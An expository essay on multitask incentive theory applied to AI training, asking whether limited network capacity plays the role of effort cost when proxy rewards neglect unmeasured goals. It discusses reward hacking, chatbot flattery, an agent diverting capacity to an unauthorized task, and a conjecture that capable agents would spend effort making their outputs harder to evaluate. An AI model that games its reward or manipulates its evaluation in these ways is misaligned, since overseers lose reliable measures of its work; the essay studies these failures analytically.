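# Finite model capacity and task interference as a substitute for effort cost

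## Why do workers neglect tasks that are not measured?

The economic theory of multitask incentives describes how paying for one part of a job changes the work a person does on the other parts. Its best-known result is that workers whose pay depends on the tasks an employer can measure tend to neglect the tasks it cannot. Weak incentives, or even a flat wage, can therefore serve the employer better than strong ones. AI safety researchers have taken up this result because AI developers face a similar problem when they train a system to raise a score that leaves out some of what they want.

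Workers in the economic theory neglect unmeasured tasks because effort is costly to them and the tasks compete for it. A trained AI system has no effort cost, so the comparison needs a substitute. One possibility is the system's limited size. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, stores what it has learned in a fixed set of numbers, and learning one task can damage its performance on another. If limited size plays the same role in networks as effort cost does in people, the neglect of unmeasured tasks should fade as networks grow. Other faults that come from training hard on an imperfect score might get worse at the same time. This argument depends on the role of effort cost in the original theory, which is narrower than it first appears.

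### The model

The theory goes back to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which opens with a debate of the time about American education. Some reformers wanted to tie teachers' pay to their students' test scores so that teachers would work harder. Critics replied that teachers would drop creative thinking, curiosity and good writing to drill the narrow skills on the test. Earlier incentive models included only one kind of effort, so they could show pay increasing effort but not diverting it from unmeasured tasks. Holmstrom shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Oliver Hart, and in *Popular information*, the Nobel committee's summary for general readers, Ellingsen, Persson and Persson (2016) credit the multitask model with changing how economists think about pay and job design.

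In the model a worker chooses a list of efforts $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$, one for each task. The efforts bring the employer a benefit $B(t)$ and cost the worker $C(t)$, a private burden that grows faster and faster as the work piles up. The employer cannot see the efforts directly. What the employer sees is a set of signals $x = \mu(t) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error, and pay is a straight-line function of those signals:

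$$w = \alpha^\top x + \beta$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed wage and each $\alpha_i$ is the pay for one more unit of measured performance. The worker also dislikes risk, to a degree $r$. Paying someone by a noisy measure makes their income partly a matter of luck, and they need compensation for that. Counting everything in money, the worker's position is worth

$$\alpha^\top \mu(t) + \beta - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha^\top \Sigma\, \alpha$$

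where $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the errors. The fixed wage $\beta$ only moves money from one party to the other. So the best contract is the one that maximizes the joint surplus, $B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2} r \alpha^\top \Sigma \alpha$, given that the worker will pick whatever efforts suit the worker.

Holmstrom and Milgrom had justified the straight-line contract in 1987 by showing that it is the best available when workers adjust their effort continuously and can watch their results come in. Holmstrom (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, illustrates this with a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If the month is nearly over and the target is far off, the salesperson can earn more by holding sales back until the next month. A constant rate per sale removes this incentive.

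Now suppose that each signal tracks one task, so that $\mu(t) = t$. A worker who does some of every task then follows a simple rule:

$$\alpha_i = C_i(t)$$

where $C_i$ is the marginal cost of task $i$, the burden of doing one more unit of it. Someone who earns 10 for each extra unit keeps going until the next unit would cost them 10.

Everything that follows depends on a second derivative of the cost function, the cross-partial $C_{12}$. It says how much the marginal cost of task 1 goes up when the worker does more of task 2. Take first the case where it is zero and the measurement errors are unrelated. The best pay rate for each task is then

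$$\alpha_i = \frac{B_i}{1 + r\, C_{ii}\, \sigma_i^2}$$

with $B_i$ the value to the employer of one more unit and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of the error. Nothing about any other task appears in this expression. A school could pay generously for test scores and creative teaching would carry on as before.

When $C_{12}$ is positive, more of one task makes the other harder to do, and the tasks are rivals. (Economists call them substitutes. If $C_{12}$ is negative they are complements, and work on one makes the other easier.) Suppose the employer can measure task 1 and has no measure at all for task 2. The best rate on task 1 becomes

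$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of task 2 the worker gives up for each extra unit of task 1. The numerator is therefore the value of a unit of task 1 minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate further to account for noise and risk. If the unmeasured work is valuable enough, the numerator is negative, and the employer would do best to penalize task 1 even though it is useful, and even if the employer could measure it perfectly. If the tasks are complements, the correction has the opposite sign, and the school should pay more for test scores than it otherwise would.

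The formula assumes that the worker does some of task 2 without pay. Most earlier models had assumed that nobody works without an incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit, $\bar t$, and need an incentive only to go past it. This matters because an employer who cannot pay for a task has to rely on the worker's willingness to do it without pay.

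The most extreme case is when the cost of effort depends only on the total, $C(t_1 + t_2)$, as when a worker divides hours between two duties and has no preference between them. An extra hour is then equally burdensome on either task, so the worker will do both only if both pay the same rate. The rate on an unmeasurable task is zero, so the rate on the measured one must also be zero, which makes a fixed wage the best contract.

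Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home-remodelling job on which the owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner if the contractor ignores the unmeasured qualities. With a flat fee, the contractor works $\bar t$ hours and is willing to divide them as the owner asks. With any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor spends every hour on speed and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for speed does no better, since the contractor then ignores the schedule and also works fewer hours in total. The proof holds even for a contractor who does not mind risk, so the case for a flat fee here does not depend on the cost of insuring the worker against bad luck.

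Holmstrom adds in his lecture that if the employer can measure quality only poorly, the two rates must still match, and both must be low. An employer can also split the job, giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. This works because tasks compete only when they are part of the same worker's cost function.

The evidence for the theory consists mostly of patterns that fit it. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure, and to use outside agents elsewhere. Holmstrom and Milgrom report a similar split in fast-food chains, where franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit, although the outlets were otherwise much alike. Franchisees have reason to look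 after the long-term value of the business because they own it, but a manager with a large sales bonus would have no such reason. Both studies compare existing contracts, so other explanations remain possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one for their own example of remodelling contracts, which is that owners change their plans so often that a deadline clause might not survive the changes.

### A worked example

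A small example separates the part that effort cost plays from the part that rivalry plays. Let the cost of two tasks be

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1^2 + t_2^2) + c\, t_1 t_2$$

so that the cross-partial $C_{12}$ is simply $c$. The employer pays a rate $\alpha_1$ for task 1 and nothing for task 2. The worker has a motive of their own for task 2, perhaps pride in the work, worth 1 per unit. Setting each marginal cost equal to its return gives two equations, $t_1 + c\,t_2 = \alpha_1$ and $c\,t_1 + t_2 = 1$, and their solution for the unmeasured task is

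$$t_2 = \frac{1 - c\,\alpha_1}{1 - c^2}$$

The table gives the worker's choices as the employer raises the pay for task 1.

| Pay rate on task 1 | Rivals ($c = 0.5$) | Independent ($c = 0$) | Complements ($c = -0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $t_1$ = 0.67, $t_2$ = 0.67 | $t_1$ = 1, $t_2$ = 1 | $t_1$ = 2, $t_2$ = 2 |
| 1.5 | $t_1$ = 1.33, $t_2$ = 0.33 | $t_1$ = 1.5, $t_2$ = 1 | $t_1$ = 2.67, $t_2$ = 2.33 |
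| 2 | $t_1$ = 2, $t_2$ = 0 | $t_1$ = 2, $t_2$ = 1 | $t_1$ = 3.33, $t_2$ = 2.67 |

With $c = 0.5$, doubling the pay for task 1 reduces effort on task 2 to zero, even though total effort rises from 1.33 to 2. With $c = 0$, each further unit of effort on either task still costs more than the one before it, but effort on task 2 stays at 1 whatever the employer pays for task 1. The neglect is therefore caused by rivalry between the tasks, not by costly effort alone.

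The best pay rate changes in the same way. Suppose a unit of either task is worth 2 to the employer and task 1 is measured without noise. The employer should pay the full 2 when the tasks are independent, but only 1 when $c = 0.5$. As $c$ approaches 1, the effort cost approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}(t_1 + t_2)^2$, which is the case of a worker dividing hours between the tasks. In that case, the worker puts all the effort into task 1 if the rate is above 1 and into task 2 if it is below 1.

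Removing the rivalry between tasks would cure neglect, but pay can also go wrong without any rivalry. Holmstrom's lecture describes an employer who values only task 1 but whose single measure, $x = t_1 + t_2$, also rises with a worthless activity he calls manipulation. If the worker has the independent cost function, with $c = 0$, and no motive except pay, then at every pay rate $\alpha$ the worker does $\alpha$ units of real work and $\alpha$ units of manipulation. If real work is worth 1 per unit, the employer does best by paying half of that, because raising $\alpha$ increases both activities. Holmstrom gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, where tighter sales goals led some managers to open accounts in customers' names without telling them.

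### From pay to AI rewards

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply the argument to AI. They compare a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, to an employment contract. No contract covers every circumstance, and in their view no reward function does either. They cite a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game for points. The system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race.

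Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this kind of incompleteness often amounts to a multitask problem. A designer who asks a robot to get coffee thinks of one task, but the robot must also avoid hurting anybody in the break room. The designer of a self-driving car can reward a fast trip without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward the small courtesies that keep traffic flowing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson as the economists. Strongly rewarding the measurable task may worsen performance on the unmeasurable one, so a designer may do better to reward speed less than is feasible, and in some cases should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

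That advice works only when the tasks are rivals, which is true of only some of their examples. In the driving example, the tasks are rivals because a car that gives way to others arrives later, no matter who or what is driving. In another example, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks over a vase in its path. The reward gives the robot no reason to spare the vase, and a smaller reward for moving boxes would not change that, just as a worker with no motive for task 2 leaves it undone at every pay rate. Weakening a reward helps only if the system would otherwise do the unmeasured task reasonably well and the reward is preventing it from doing so. Some skills, such as writing correct code and explaining it clearly, do not conflict in the world, so something inside the system would have to make them rivals. The passage on multitasking contains no counterpart to $C(t)$ that could do this.

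Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognize that people bring their own interests to a job, while an AI system's goal comes from its designer. They argue that a conflict appears anyway as soon as the stated reward departs from what the designer wanted. This is a good reason to expect distortion in general, as in the manipulation example, but it does not show that tasks compete with each other, which neglect requires.

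Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most people dislike work, whereas a developer can in principle design an AI agent's reward so that it has no inclination to shirk. Kolt (2026) argues similarly in the *Notre Dame Law Review* that law and economics developed its tools for motivating agents around human self-interest, while AI agents are "wired differently". In the model's terms, the objection is that a trained system has no effort cost $C(t)$. The worker's rule, $\alpha_i = C_i(t)$, then has no cost to balance the reward, so even the smallest reward would call for unlimited work on every rewarded task. Real systems do not behave this way, so something else must limit their work. Some recent models replace effort cost with a limit on resources. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), for example, an AI agent divides a fixed capacity between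 useful work and an unauthorized task.

### How training works

Testing whether a network's size can play this role requires some machine learning terms. A **parameter** is one of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Together, the parameters determine the network's output for any input and store everything it has learned. According to Hadfield and Koh, the language models behind current AI agents have hundreds of billions of parameters.

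The **loss** measures how badly the network is doing on its training examples, and training consists of reducing it. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss on that word is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9.

The **gradient** is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each measuring how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Because different tasks use the same parameters, a step that helps one task can help or harm another.

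**Pretraining** is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model picks up a wide range of skills this way, most of which nobody specified. **Fine-tuning** is any further training on a narrower set of examples or toward a narrower goal. The skills left over from pretraining are loosely comparable to the worker's own motive for task 2, because the model already has them and fine-tuning may not reward them.

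In **reinforcement learning**, a system produces its own outputs or actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The reward can come from a program, such as a test that checks whether code runs, or from a second model that has learned to predict how human judges would rate an answer. Both are **proxy rewards**, scores that stand in for what the designer wants. A proxy reward plays the same role in training as measured performance does in a pay contract.

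**Goodhart's law**, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people or programs optimize it. For example, test scores may be a fair guide to learning until schools begin to teach to the test. The law doesn't specify the cause, so it covers both a teacher who neglects creative work and a bank manager who invents accounts.

The last term, **KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler), measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained model $P$ and the model $Q$ that it started from, it is

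$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible outputs $x$. If the starting model gave each of two answers half of the time and the trained model gives the first one 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. If the trained model always gives the first answer, it is 0.69, and if nothing has changed it is zero. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally gives a different number, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Researchers often use it as a gauge of how hard training has pushed a model toward its proxy reward, though a model can also move a long way from its starting point without gaining any reward.

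## What must a limit do to take the place of effort cost?

An agent that does not mind working can still face rivalry between tasks if both of them need something that it has only a fixed amount of. Suppose it divides a budget $B$ between two tasks, and $e_i$ units of the budget produce quality $g(e_i)$, with each further unit adding less than the one before. If the reward puts weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ on the two qualities, the agent's total is $v_1 g(e_1) + v_2 g(e_2)$. At the best division,

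$$v_1\, g'(e_1) = v_2\, g'(e_2) = \mu$$

The number $\mu$ is the **shadow price** of the budget, the amount by which the total would rise if the budget were one unit larger. In the economic model, the worker worked on each task until its marginal cost equalled its pay. Here the shadow price replaces the marginal cost. A larger weight on task 1 raises the shadow price, so task 2 gets less of the budget even though its own weight has not changed. For instance, when $g(e) = \sqrt{e}$, doubling the weight on one of two equally weighted tasks cuts the other's share from a half to a fifth.

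A limit can take the place of effort cost only under three conditions. First, it has to bind, meaning that the agent would do better with more of the limited resource and $\mu$ is above zero. Someone with ten free hours and two one-hour errands has limited time, but a bigger reward for one errand doesn't take time away from the other.

The tasks must also draw on the same limited resource. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model could end the competition between two tasks by giving them to two people. A developer can do much the same by training a separate network for each task, because neither task then reduces the capacity available to the other, even if both networks are full.

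Finally, the training signal must be able to move the resource from one task to another. If a developer freezes the parameters that one skill depends on, fine-tuning on a second skill cannot repurpose them, however little spare capacity the network has.

A worker who divides hours between two duties meets all three conditions, because every extra hour is a burden, both duties use hours, and pay determines how the worker divides them. For an AI system, it matters which resource is scarce, since a larger network has more parameters but not necessarily more of anything else.

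### A budget of computation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the multitask model over to AI by replacing the worker's effort cost with a fixed budget. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has several dimensions, $N \geq 2$.
2. The evaluation covers only $K$ of them, with $K < N$.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
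4. The agent divides finite resources among the dimensions, so that $\sum_i e_i \leq B$.
5. An agent with $T$ tools that it can combine faces at least $T + s\,T(T-1)/2$ dimensions of quality, where $s$ is the fraction of tool pairs that interact.

The fifth axiom supports a separate result about agents that use tools, and the main result needs only the other four. Ten tools that all interact would create at least 55 dimensions. As tools are added, the share of dimensions that the evaluation covers shrinks toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

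The designer values the output at $\sum_i w_i q_i$, where $q_i = g_i(e_i)$ is the quality on dimension $i$. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing $\sum_i v_i\, g_i(e_i)$, with effective weights

$$v_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i \\ (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the weight that the evaluation puts on dimension $i$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than aims the agent shares with the designer, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang propose estimating $\lambda$ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The term $(1-\lambda)w_i$ corresponds to the worker's pride in unmeasured work. As long as the agent puts something into every dimension, its choice satisfies the first-order condition $v_i\, g_i'(e_i) = \mu$,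 which extends the two-task rule to $N$ tasks.

By their Proposition 1, the agent puts less into every unevaluated dimension than the designer would with the same budget, and the designer ends up with less value. (If some dimensions get nothing, the agent puts in less or the same.) The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight to the designer's, which is $1-\lambda$ on an unevaluated dimension and higher on an evaluated one, because $r_i$ adds to it. Suppose the agent put more into some unevaluated dimension than the designer would. Because returns diminish, the agent would be accepting a low return there, which is consistent only with a low shadow price. At that price the agent would also put more than the designer into every other dimension, so the total would exceed the budget $B$, which is impossible.

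The same weights explain some over-investment. If human raters have trouble telling an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, the evaluation gives user satisfaction more weight than the designer does. The agent then invests too much in pleasing the user, which is how Wang and Huang explain chatbot flattery. They report no experiments and leave tests that vary $B$ to future work.

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". That conclusion depends on the budget always binding, which they ensure by assuming that more effort always improves quality, on every dimension and at every level. If quality stopped improving at some finite level of effort and the budget could cover that level on every dimension, an agent with $\lambda$ below 1 would put that much effort into all of them, including the unevaluated ones. There would be budget left over,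 so the contradiction in the proof would disappear.

The stated reason for assuming a finite budget is that "all inference consumes finite computation". Inference is the running of a trained model, so $B$ is the computation that the model may use on a job. A developer can raise $B$ by letting the same network run for longer, and the argument does not involve the number of parameters. Proposition 1 may be a good account of neglect under a computing limit, but it gives no reason to think that a network runs out of room for skills.

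The budget is also less of a constraint when the same work improves several dimensions. Wang and Huang give the example of careful reasoning, which can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so effort on an evaluated dimension also benefits an unevaluated one. They say that this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as the overlap is imperfect. They make this point outside the proof, which assumes that the quality of each dimension depends only on the effort spent on that dimension. In the economists' terms, tasks that benefit from the same work are closer to complements.

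### Would a larger budget cure the neglect?

Proposition 1 compares two uses of the same budget and does not show how the loss changes as the budget grows. A small calculation shows that this depends on how quality responds to effort. Suppose there are two dimensions, each worth 1 to the designer, and the evaluation covers only the first, with a reward weight of 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent's effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The loss is the most value the same budget could produce for the designer, minus the value the designer gets.

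If quality is $\sqrt{e}$, the agent splits the budget 80/20 whatever its size, where the designer would split it evenly. The loss is

$$\left(\sqrt{2} - \sqrt{0.8} - \sqrt{0.2}\right)\sqrt{B} \approx 0.073\sqrt{B}$$

so it grows from 0.07 at $B = 1$ to 0.73 at $B = 100$. The designer still gains from the larger budget. Quality on the neglected dimension rises from 0.45 to 4.5, but the result stays about 5% short of the best possible.

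If quality is $1 - e^{-e_i}$, it approaches a ceiling of 1. The first-order condition becomes $e_1 = e_2 + \ln 2$, so the agent favours the evaluated dimension by 0.69 units at any budget above 0.69. The loss is about $0.121\,e^{-B/2}$, which falls from 0.045 at $B = 2$ to 0.0008 at $B = 10$. A logarithm, $\ln(1+e_i)$, lies between the two cases because it has no ceiling but flattens faster than a square root. Its loss is $\ln(9/8)$, or 0.118, at every budget from 1 upward.

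| Budget $B$ | Loss if quality is $\sqrt{e}$ | Loss if quality is $\ln(1+e)$ | Loss if quality is $1-\exp(-e)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.118 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.118 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.229 | 0.118 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.726 | 0.118 | practically 0 |

The shadow price falls toward zero in all three columns, so a falling price is not enough to end the neglect. The loss also depends on how much of the budget is in the wrong place. With the square root, that amount is always 30% of the budget, so it grows with the budget, and faster than the price falls. With a ceiling, it stays at 0.35 units while the price drops sharply. A larger budget therefore removes the loss only where quality saturates, as with spelling in a short letter. The thoroughness of a long investigation may have no ceiling that matters in practice.

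Even a ceiling does not help if the agent has no motive to improve on the unevaluated dimension. When $\lambda = 1$, the second weight is zero, so the agent puts its whole budget into the first dimension. The loss is $(1-e^{-B/2})^2$, which rises from 0.40 at $B = 2$ to 0.99 at $B = 10$.

In two other models with a budget, a bigger budget also may not help. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study a designer who steers copies of a language model through prompts that describe the desired output only coarsely. Like Wang and Huang, they interpret the budget as computation at run time. They prove that a larger budget scales up the outputs the designer can obtain from one copy but does not change the proportions available. In one of their examples, the designer wants equal amounts of two characteristics, and the reward depends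 on two features, one for each characteristic. The model can also produce something the designer does not want, which adds 0.6 to both features per unit of budget. A unit divided evenly between the wanted characteristics adds only 0.5 to each feature, so the unwanted output scores higher at every budget.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, the agent's score for its unauthorized task rises with the logarithm of the computing capacity spent on it, so that score has no ceiling either. If the risk of an economy-wide loss from diverting capacity to this task stays the same, extra capacity increases both useful work and diversion. At the paper's example values, about 90% of an added unit goes to useful work if agents already divert 3% of capacity, but only about 14% does if they divert 87%. If the risk changes too, diversion can grow by more than the capacity added, which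 reduces useful work.

A ceiling on honest quality can also lead the agent to manipulate its evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would spend part of its budget on making its output harder to evaluate, because further honest work would bring it so little. The designer could then be worse off with a more capable agent. They have only a partial proof, but the example with a ceiling shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent has a third activity, manipulation, which adds 0.01 to its score per unit of budget and produces nothing of value. At $B = 2$ another unit of real work adds about 0.26, so the agent spends nothing on manipulation. At about $B = 8.5$ real work also adds only 0.01, and every further unit of budget goes into manipulation. By then the loss from neglect has fallen below 0.002. The manipulation in this example wastes only budget that had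 little other use, but it would do real harm if it also weakened the evaluation, as Wang and Huang suppose.

### A limit in the world

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, put the scarcity outside the agent. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Only states that satisfy a resource constraint $R(s) \leq 0$ are possible. Since $R$ also rises with every attribute, the world cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute has a minimum value $b_i$. The person gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

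They prove (Theorem 1) that if this process settles on some state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy does mention, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For every utility level $u$, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least $u$ must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. This condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete proxy and any $u$, a low enough floor on an unmentioned attribute guarantees that optimizing the proxy brings utility down to $u$ or below.

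Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designers' utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' attention and the space on the screen. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being.

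Suppose that no attribute can go below zero and that the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both at 7.07 and diversity and well-being are at zero, which gives a utility of 14.1. If the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, utility is 16. A steady shift toward revenue and engagement first raises utility to 20, when all four attributes reach 5, and then lowers it to 14.1.

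This model places no limit on the robot, and its theorems hold whatever algorithm the robot uses. Users have only so many hours in a day. A larger recommendation model does not give them more, and it might only reach the harmful maximum of the proxy sooner. A self-driving car faces the same kind of trade-off, since it arrives later if it lets others go first.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the condition in Theorem 2 is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough. For example, if a recommendation system starts with all four attributes at 3, its utility rises from 12 to 14.1 even though it ends up ignoring diversity and well-being entirely. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can plainly fail when there is a limit to how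 bad things can get.

Neth suggests a simpler condition, Minimal Balance, which requires that at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor in the best possible states. If this holds, then by Theorem 1 a state that maximizes the proxy never maximizes true utility. The recommendation example meets this condition because diversity is at 5 in the best state. A stricter version, Actual Balance, requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and that every state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. If this holds, maximizing the proxy leaves people worse off than if the robot had done nothing. Both conditions depend on what people value and which states are possible, so the size of the agent does not affect them.

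A reward that includes every attribute a person cares about can fail for the same reason if it weighs them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call a state "optimizing" if no attribute can be raised without lowering another. They prove that some proxy that rises with every attribute leads to the optimizing state that people like least. For example, a restaurant agent rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely. In the recommendation example, a proxy that weights revenue 100 times as heavily as each of the other attributes leads to a utility of about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 from a proxy that leaves two attributes out.

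The result depends on the shape of the set of possible states. If each of the four attributes had its own limit of 5, every proxy that rises with all four would be highest only when all of them were at 5. So wrong weights do damage only when the attributes share a limit.

### Unrewarded and penalized behaviour

In Theorem 1 the unmentioned attributes fall to their floors, although the proxy contains nothing against them. They fall because they use up resources. In the notation of the budget model, the net return to the agent from putting one more unit into task $i$ is

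$$v_i\, g_i'(e_i) - \mu$$

For an unrewarded task, $v_i$ is zero and the net return is $-\mu$. A binding limit therefore penalises everything the reward leaves out, at a rate equal to the shadow price. If the limit does not bind, the penalty is zero and nothing removes the unrewarded behaviour.

The recommendation system shows the difference if all four attributes start at 1, well inside its limit. The robot can raise revenue and engagement to 7 each without changing diversity or well-being, and utility rises from 4 to 16. The limit binds at that point. To gain the last 0.14 points of proxy utility, the robot has to reduce diversity and well-being to 0, and utility falls to 14.1.

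A penalty works even when capacity is not scarce. If the proxy subtracted points for diverse content, the robot would remove that content from the start, no matter how much room it had. Designers can create such penalties by accident. A reward for code that deducts a little for every word penalizes explanatory comments, even if the designer only wanted to discourage rambling. A larger network would not change this, because the deduction is part of the reward.

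*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an extreme case of an unrewarded good in a model of economic growth. A powerful AI system maximizes consumption of one good and gives no value to a second, which might be fresh water or breathable air. Providing the second good uses output that could go to the first or to investment, so the system provides as little of it as possible, typically none. The paper also considers a world where nobody has yet discovered how to provide the first good without the second, so the system has to keep providing both. This dependence is the extreme form of the overlap that softens Wang and Huang's result.

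Spare capacity does not guarantee that an unrewarded behaviour survives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that their robot could destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. To exclude this, they have to assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers unmentioned attributes only as far as its gains require. Training may not be efficient in this sense. A step that improves one skill may damage another for reasons other than a shortage of capacity, and more capacity might not prevent that damage.

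A limit on computation also affects unrewarded behaviour differently from a limit on parameters. An agent allocates computation afresh for each job, so a dimension with zero weight gets none, however large the budget. A network's parameters, however, already encode skills from pretraining, and an unrewarded skill remains until training changes the parameters it depends on. Spare parameters might therefore preserve an unrewarded skill, but they would not create one.

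*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) places the limit in the network's capacity. It treats a fully trained language model as making its prediction error as small as its capacity $M$ allows. Allocating that capacity resembles filling a knapsack with divisible goods, where the best plan is to start with the goods that have the most value for their size. If the training data mix ordinary web text with a share $r$ of text that is dense in facts, the dense text becomes worth learning only once $r$ or $M$ passes a threshold, because below it the web text is a better use of the capacity.

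This model meets all three conditions: capacity binds, both kinds of text draw on it, and the mix of training data determines how the learner divides it. A larger network also reduces the neglect, as we would expect from the comparison with effort cost. But the neglected text still counts toward the loss, so it is more like a poorly paid task than an unpaid one. The model assumes that training always finds the best use of the available capacity, and it does not specify how a real network would share its parameters between skills.

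## How does a network divide limited room among features?

A network's parameters limit how much it can store, and the width of its layers limits how much it can represent at once while processing an input. The theory of how training divides this limited room is most explicit for width, while the best measurements concern parameters.

### Features as directions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A layer that produces 1,000 numbers has a width of 1,000, and its activations are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word **feature** for a property of the input that a network responds to, such as the colour red in an image. It assumes that the network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has the direction $W_i$ and is present with strength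 $x_i$, the activations are the sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$ Some of the support for this view comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Taking the embedding for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the embedding for "queen".

A later layer can read a feature by measuring how far the activations extend in its direction. If all the directions are at right angles, other features don't affect the reading, but a space has room for only as many such directions as it has dimensions. In superposition, a network represents more features than that by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, where a reading of one feature also picks up some of any overlapping feature that is present.

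Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research since 2022, gives a very small example. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is present, a negative $h$ means the second is, and zero means neither is. This code fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each is present independently with probability $p$, the expected squared error over both features is $2p^2$. Using the number for the first feature alone, and always reporting the second as absent, gives an expected error of $p$. When $p$ is 5%, sharing gives an error of 0.005 instead of 0.05. When $p$ is 50%, sharing has no advantage.

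The code also depends on how the next layer reads it. Many networks use a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero so that one feature doesn't affect the reading of the other. A layer that could only multiply and add would capture only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features were.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. With dense features, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

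Interference causes errors when features that share room appear together. Suppose three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. With a ReLU, the network can recover any one of them perfectly if it appears alone. If all three appear with equal strength, they add up to zero, and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no features.

### The price of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the sharing of dimensions as an allocation problem. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

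$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

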